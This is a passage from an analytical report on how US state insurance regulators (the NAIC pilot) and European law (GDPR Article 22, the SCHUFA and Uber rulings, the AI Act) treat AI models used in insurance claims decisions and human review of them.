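Twelve states joined the pilot, which began in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Most chose one to ten insurers, and two chose more than ten, according to March minutes from NAIC (2026). The states chose fewer health insurers than life insurers or property and casualty insurers, so the pilot will probably reveal less about refusals to cover medical care than about other uses of AI.

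Some states used the forms in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as surveys. By June, at least one had reached the high-risk form while others had not yet sent anything, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). The regulators met almost weekly and took training in data science. In public updates through August, they mostly discussed unclear definitions and the wide range of AI use among insurers. The updates included no error rates for claims models and no statement that the pilot had found wrongful denials.

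The best evidence about human oversight came from Imsirovic, an AM Best analyst, in the August minutes from NAIC (2026). He said that when he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human is in the loop. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether companies were putting this into written procedures. Imsirovic replied that most of the answers came in conversation and that he had not seen much documentation. AM Best does not collect such data formally, so this is one analyst's impression, but it suggests that examiners should ask insurers for proof of human oversight.

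Imsirovic proposed asking insurers for an example in which a person challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. An insurer that handles a million claims could surely find one, so the rate at which people intervene would be better evidence. If doctors changed only 3 of 50,000 recommended denials, either the model is extraordinarily accurate or the doctors are reviewing in name only. An independent review of a few hundred of those files would show which.

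The NAIC group planned to consider a final version of the forms at its November 16, 2026 meeting, which is listed in NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026). California is also running its own survey of insurers' AI use, governance and vendors. The state will hold a public workshop on December 15, and responses are due December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). California's insurance department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards.

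### Objections over cost and confidentiality

Hilton (2025), in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that insurers' trade groups objected that companies could not decline to take part in the pilot, that it had no fixed length and that its findings might lead to penalties. Regulators, however, can choose whether to use the pilot's forms. Foley & Lardner, in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, advises insurers to treat a request much like the early stage of an examination.

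Small companies are likely to find the cost hardest to bear. Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, an AI governance firm, told regulators in March that large insurers tend to have more full-time staff for this work. Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, said in June that companies may not be able to identify all of their models. This difficulty is a reason to allow time for the first inventory, but also a good reason to require one, since insurers cannot test models they do not know they have.

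The September draft includes several concessions to limit insurers' compliance costs. An insurer can offer an existing inventory instead of filling in the first form, a department may accept answers the insurer gave another state, and regulators should drop questions outside the scope of their inquiry. The draft also states that its governance questions do not create new requirements, which life insurers had wanted the NAIC to make clear.

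The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, asked for narrower questions so that its members would not breach confidentiality agreements with AI vendors, according to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates For Less Regulation Of AI By States*. This could be a problem for insurers with old contracts, but the bulletin already directs insurers to negotiate terms in new contracts that let vendors cooperate with regulators.

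### When test results can become evidence

Insurers also worry that others might see the answers they give regulators. A court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce its AI review board's documents on nH Predict, so plaintiffs can obtain governance records. Bad-faith law already gives some insurers a reason not to test their models, and the risk of disclosure adds to it.

Suppose an insurer that never tests its model has a 10% chance of losing a $50 million bad-faith case, an expected cost of $5 million. Testing would cost $500,000 and let the insurer fix enough errors to halve its chance of losing. But if it still lost, plaintiffs could use the test report to prove that it knew about the remaining errors, which could raise the award to $120 million. With that award, the expected cost with testing is $6.5 million, so the insurer is better off not testing. If plaintiffs could not use the report,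 the expected cost with testing would be $3 million. Testing lowers the insurer's expected cost as long as the award stays below $90 million.

The example is based on a pessimistic view of juries, but a report might help an insurer that found a fault and fixed it quickly. A regulator can also remove much of the benefit of ignorance by asking when the insurer last tested the model, because failing to give a date would itself hurt the insurer.

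Regulators' main answer is to keep what they receive confidential. When David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association asked in March whether that protection would continue, Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, said his state would use the tool in financial analysis, where confidentiality applies. Ommen gave the same assurance for Iowa's financial and market conduct examinations. The September draft provides for confidentiality to the extent that each state's law grants it.

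This protection mainly covers material in the regulator's hands, so a plaintiff can usually still ask the insurer for its own copy of a test report. Some states, including Illinois, also give insurers a privilege for certain voluntary compliance audits. Such a privilege would encourage testing, but it would also deny policyholders some of the best evidence that an insurer knew its model was rejecting valid claims. One compromise would be to protect the test report only if the insurer corrects the errors and pays the people affected, while leaving the original claim records open to plaintiffs.

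In November 2026, a White House task force urged agencies to make a similar trade-off by limiting AI developers' regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that developers would report serious cyber incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). That proposal concerns action by agencies, but much of what insurers fear is private lawsuits, which a state insurance department cannot waive.

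### Advisory labels and decision logs

An insurer can also reduce scrutiny by describing a tool as advisory. The September draft distinguishes between systems that automate a decision, systems that augment it by suggesting an answer to a human, and systems that support it by giving information without a suggested answer. It counts only automation and augmentation as having a direct consumer impact. The table applies these definitions to some familiar tools.

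| Tool | Likely label | Direct consumer impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Model that approves requests by itself | Automate | Yes |
| Model that recommends a denial to a doctor | Augment | Yes |
| Length-of-stay estimate that helps set review dates | Support | Probably not |
| Language model that summarises a patient's records | Support | Probably not |

A system that recommends denial to a doctor is therefore counted, which is better than counting only fully automatic denials. A regulator could also challenge the "support" label for a length-of-stay estimate or a summary that sways decisions, because the draft exempts internal tools only if they do not "determine or materially affect" an outcome for a particular consumer.

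Cigna's PxDx could be missing from the inventory because the draft defines an AI model as something that learns from data, and PxDx follows a fixed list. It might still count as an AI system, which the draft defines more broadly. In June, an industry representative asked whether rules-based tools were in scope, and the working group invited written comments. Regulators should ask about rules engines by name because many insurers and Medicaid plans still use them.

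An inventory makes it much harder for an insurer to deny that a tool exists. In *Huskey*, the court noted that State Farm did not seem sure which fraud-screening tools it had, which it could have checked quickly in an up-to-date inventory. An inventory would not have helped the three women in the Cigna case, who needed to know whether PxDx had handled their own claims. An insurer can show that only if it logs the software's output and the reviewer's actions on each claim, which the draft forms do not require.

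With such a log, an examiner could check whether a tool that the insurer labeled advisory on the form influences decisions, using the comparison suggested earlier for nH Predict. If the insurer ended coverage by day 20 for 40% of patients with short predicted stays, but for only 10% of equally ill patients with long predicted stays, the tool would be influencing decisions.

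## European law on when a score counts as a decision

US state insurance regulators mostly ask insurers to document and test their models, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, can forbid an insurer from leaving the decision to a model. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be an automated decision, even when another company formally acts on it.

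### Article 22 and a refused claim

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the company also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

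Suppose an insurer's software refuses a €4,000 claim for back treatment and sends the letter before anyone has read the file. Refusing money claimed under a policy has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies. Because the software used medical records, the insurer cannot rely on the contract exception alone.

The contract exception might be enough for a claim on a dented car, but regulators read it narrowly. The German insurers' association, GDV, complains in its position paper *Evaluation of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* that German authorities usually consider automation unnecessary for an insurance contract because a person could do the same work. They also accept consent only if the customer could have chosen to have a person handle the claim from the start.

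GDV argues that these limits delay simple claims and raise premiums. Its best example is a car accident in which the injured driver claims from the other driver's insurer. She has no contract with that insurer, so the contract exception cannot apply, however simple the claim. GDV would replace the ban with a duty to disclose the automation and, on request, to explain the main reasons and have a person review the decision. That would be quicker, but it would protect only people who ask. If claimants asked for review as often as Medicare Advantage patients appealed nursing facility denials in June 2024, 82 of every 100 refusals would get no human review.

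It is less clear whether Article 22 restricts automatic approvals. Paying a claim also has a legal effect, but an adviser to the EU court has suggested that the article covers only serious effects. German law already exempts automated decisions that grant a request under an insurance contract. In a comment on a draft reform, GDV asked legislators to keep that exemption and also allow fully automated review of benefit claims.

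### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

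The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that last argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found the word "decision" broad enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is the automated decision.

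The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the person affected never objects.

The score therefore still falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. This makes the European rule stronger than US state bans on using AI as the sole basis for a denial, which a doctor's signature might satisfy. Lawyers at the firm Matheson named insurance among the sectors the ruling could affect, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ruling to concern service-providers using AI*.

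German courts have since read the ruling narrowly. In OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg appeal court held that a score counts as a decision only if the other company's choice depends decisively on it, and that possible influence is not enough. The Munich appeal court reasoned similarly in a case published as Gesetze Bayern's *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025). It saw no basis for a general ban on scoring a person, because a court has to examine each decision separately. Regulators have been more willing to act. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for use in automated decisions without that person's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny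 in Europe*.

### Scores that an insurer calls advisory

Humana's use of naviHealth's tool resembles the SCHUFA arrangement, because one company makes a prediction and another decides whether to pay. A court applying European law would ask how closely the insurer's decisions followed the prediction. The table applies the ruling to invented cases in which a vendor supplies the score.

| How the insurer uses the score | What happens to 100 people | Is the score likely to be a decision? |
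|---|---|---|
| Ends nursing cover when the predicted stay runs out | 95 lose cover on the predicted date | Yes |
| Schedules a review for the predicted date | Reviewers end cover for 40 and extend it for 60 | Probably not |
| Refuses claims with a high fraud score after a brief check | Staff refuse 97 | Yes |
| Sends claims with a high fraud score to an investigator | All 100 wait, and the investigator refuses 30 | Probably not for the refusals, possibly for the delay |

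The Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement between scores and refusals can be misleading. If 97 of the 100 suspicious claims really were fraudulent, careful investigators would also refuse 97. An insurer in that position could argue that its refusals depended on the investigators' evidence, and would need records of that evidence to prove it.

The SCHUFA ruling covers scores that largely settle the outcome. A European insurer would probably fall outside it if it could prove that its tool was only a planning aid, as UnitedHealth says of nH Predict, even if the tool affected the timing of reviews. The ruling therefore leaves out much of the important influence that models have on claims handling.

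The ruling is also harder to apply to a model an insurer builds itself. The Court was concerned with three-party arrangements, in which the company that refuses the customer cannot explain the score. An insurer with its own model has all the information needed to explain it. The claimant can still argue that the refusal itself was solely automated because the human review was nominal.

### What counted as human review in Amsterdam

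Drivers from London made that argument against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three of their cases on April 4, 2023. In one case, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber argued that software using dozens of rules detected the suspected fraud and two employees then made the decision. Internal protocols required the employees to consider facts besides the software's output.

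The court held that Uber had broken Article 22 in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and there was no sign that it had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the employees' work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

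Written protocols did not help Uber, because the court wanted evidence of what employees had done in the individual cases. An insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches would have trouble meeting that standard. Uber had to support its own account of the human review in the Amsterdam case, whereas the three women in the Cigna case had to find evidence against the insurer's records.

An interview is imperfect proof, since an insurer could phone every claimant for two minutes without changing any decisions. But a call would at least let a patient point out that her therapy notes were missing, which a doctor's signature alone would not.

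The court also treated Ola's fraud probability score as an automated decision. This precedent is unfavourable for insurers that score claims for fraud, though Dutch appeal rulings do not bind courts in other countries.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over automated decisions about drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems had, with no human involved, temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR and that Uber said it would appeal. Uber maintains that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent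 removals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

The temporary suspensions matter most for insurers. The authority considered them significant because a suspended driver cannot earn money. Freezing a claim because of a fraud score could also be significant for someone whose house is uninhabitable, even if the insurer eventually pays, but a week's delay in paying for a broken phone probably would not be.

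The fine also avoids a weakness of most remedies for false denials, which depend on the people affected. The case began with a complaint on behalf of just over 170 drivers, but the authority could punish the practice as a whole. However, it punished the lack of human involvement and did not need to establish how many of the suspended drivers were innocent.

### The right to an explanation

A person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that requires in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

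According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Clyde & Co's *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access* (2025) says the ruling has practical consequences for companies including insurers.

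For a nursing stay, such an explanation might be that the model predicted 20 days because the file recorded that the patient lived with her daughter, and would have predicted 27 if she lived alone. If her daughter moved out last year, the patient now knows to correct that record. Explaining fraud scores has a real drawback, because telling a claimant that the same claim would have passed three months after the policy began, rather than ten days after, also tells dishonest customers how long to wait.

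Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. The Amsterdam court had already rejected Uber's and Ola's attempts to withhold everything on trade secrecy grounds.

The right to an explanation may not cover advisory tools. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) notes that the Amsterdam court limited the right to solely automated decisions, whereas the Austrian regulator had granted a request in 2020 where the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. Under the Dutch reading, a claimant who suspects that a score decided her claim has much the same problem as the members who sued Cigna, because she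 must show how much the score mattered before she can make the insurer explain it. SCHUFA helps her if an outside vendor's score decided the claim, but otherwise the insurer still benefits legally from calling its tool advisory.

### An Austrian ruling on an insurer's data notice

European courts have ruled much more often on credit and platform work than on insurance claims. The closest case on claims seems to be *TE OGH 2022/11/23 7Ob112/22d* (2022), from Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof. In its data notice, the insurer told customers that programs partly determined its duty to pay claims, using criteria that were based on actuarial experience and provided an objective standard. Customers could refuse the automated process and have employees handle everything.

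A consumer association challenged six clauses in the notice, including one from the passage on automated processing, and the court barred the insurer from using any of them. The court rejected the insurer's argument that the notice merely gave information, because customers had to confirm in their applications that they had taken note of it, which could imply agreement to its contents. The notice therefore had to meet the legal standards for contract terms, including clarity.

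The suit was about the wording of the notice, not whether the programs had refused any valid claims. But it means that an insurer can break Austrian law by mentioning software in its documents, even though doing so might have protected UnitedHealth from the contract claims in Minnesota.

### The AI Act and EIOPA's opinion

The EU's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on systems it lists as high-risk. In insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not mention claims decisions or any use in car and home insurance. A model that refuses health insurance claims is therefore generally not high-risk, although a model that prices the same policy is. A claims model might still qualify if a public authority, or a body acting for one, uses it to decide who is eligible for public healthcare.

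The omission also leaves most insurance claims outside the Act's right to an explanation. That right covers the AI system's role and applies when a company bases a decision with serious effects on a listed high-risk system, even if a human made the final decision. For the decisions it covers, it would fill the gap Metikoš identified.

An amendment postponed the duties for listed systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, which gives insurers more time to prepare their pricing models. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect in July 2026.

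In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI systems outside the high-risk list, including those used for claims. In it, EIOPA explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. It expects insurers to match their controls to the risk, keep records, be able to explain results and provide human oversight. Like the American regulators' bulletin, the opinion creates no new duties and sets no maximum rate of false denials.

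### Looser rules on automated decisions

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would resolve GDV's main complaint about the contract exception. The exception would still not cover the injured driver who has no contract with the insurer, and the extra conditions for health data would still limit automated refusals of medical claims.

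The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already generally permits solely automated decisions if the company tells people about the decisions and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a nominal review should not change its status. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, though RPC's *CJEU rules on what constitutes “automated decision-making” under the GDPR* predicts that it will influence them.

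British law keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use health data. An insurer could let software refuse a claim for a stolen bicycle and have a person review the refusal only if the owner asks, but it would have much less freedom to do this with a claim for physiotherapy.
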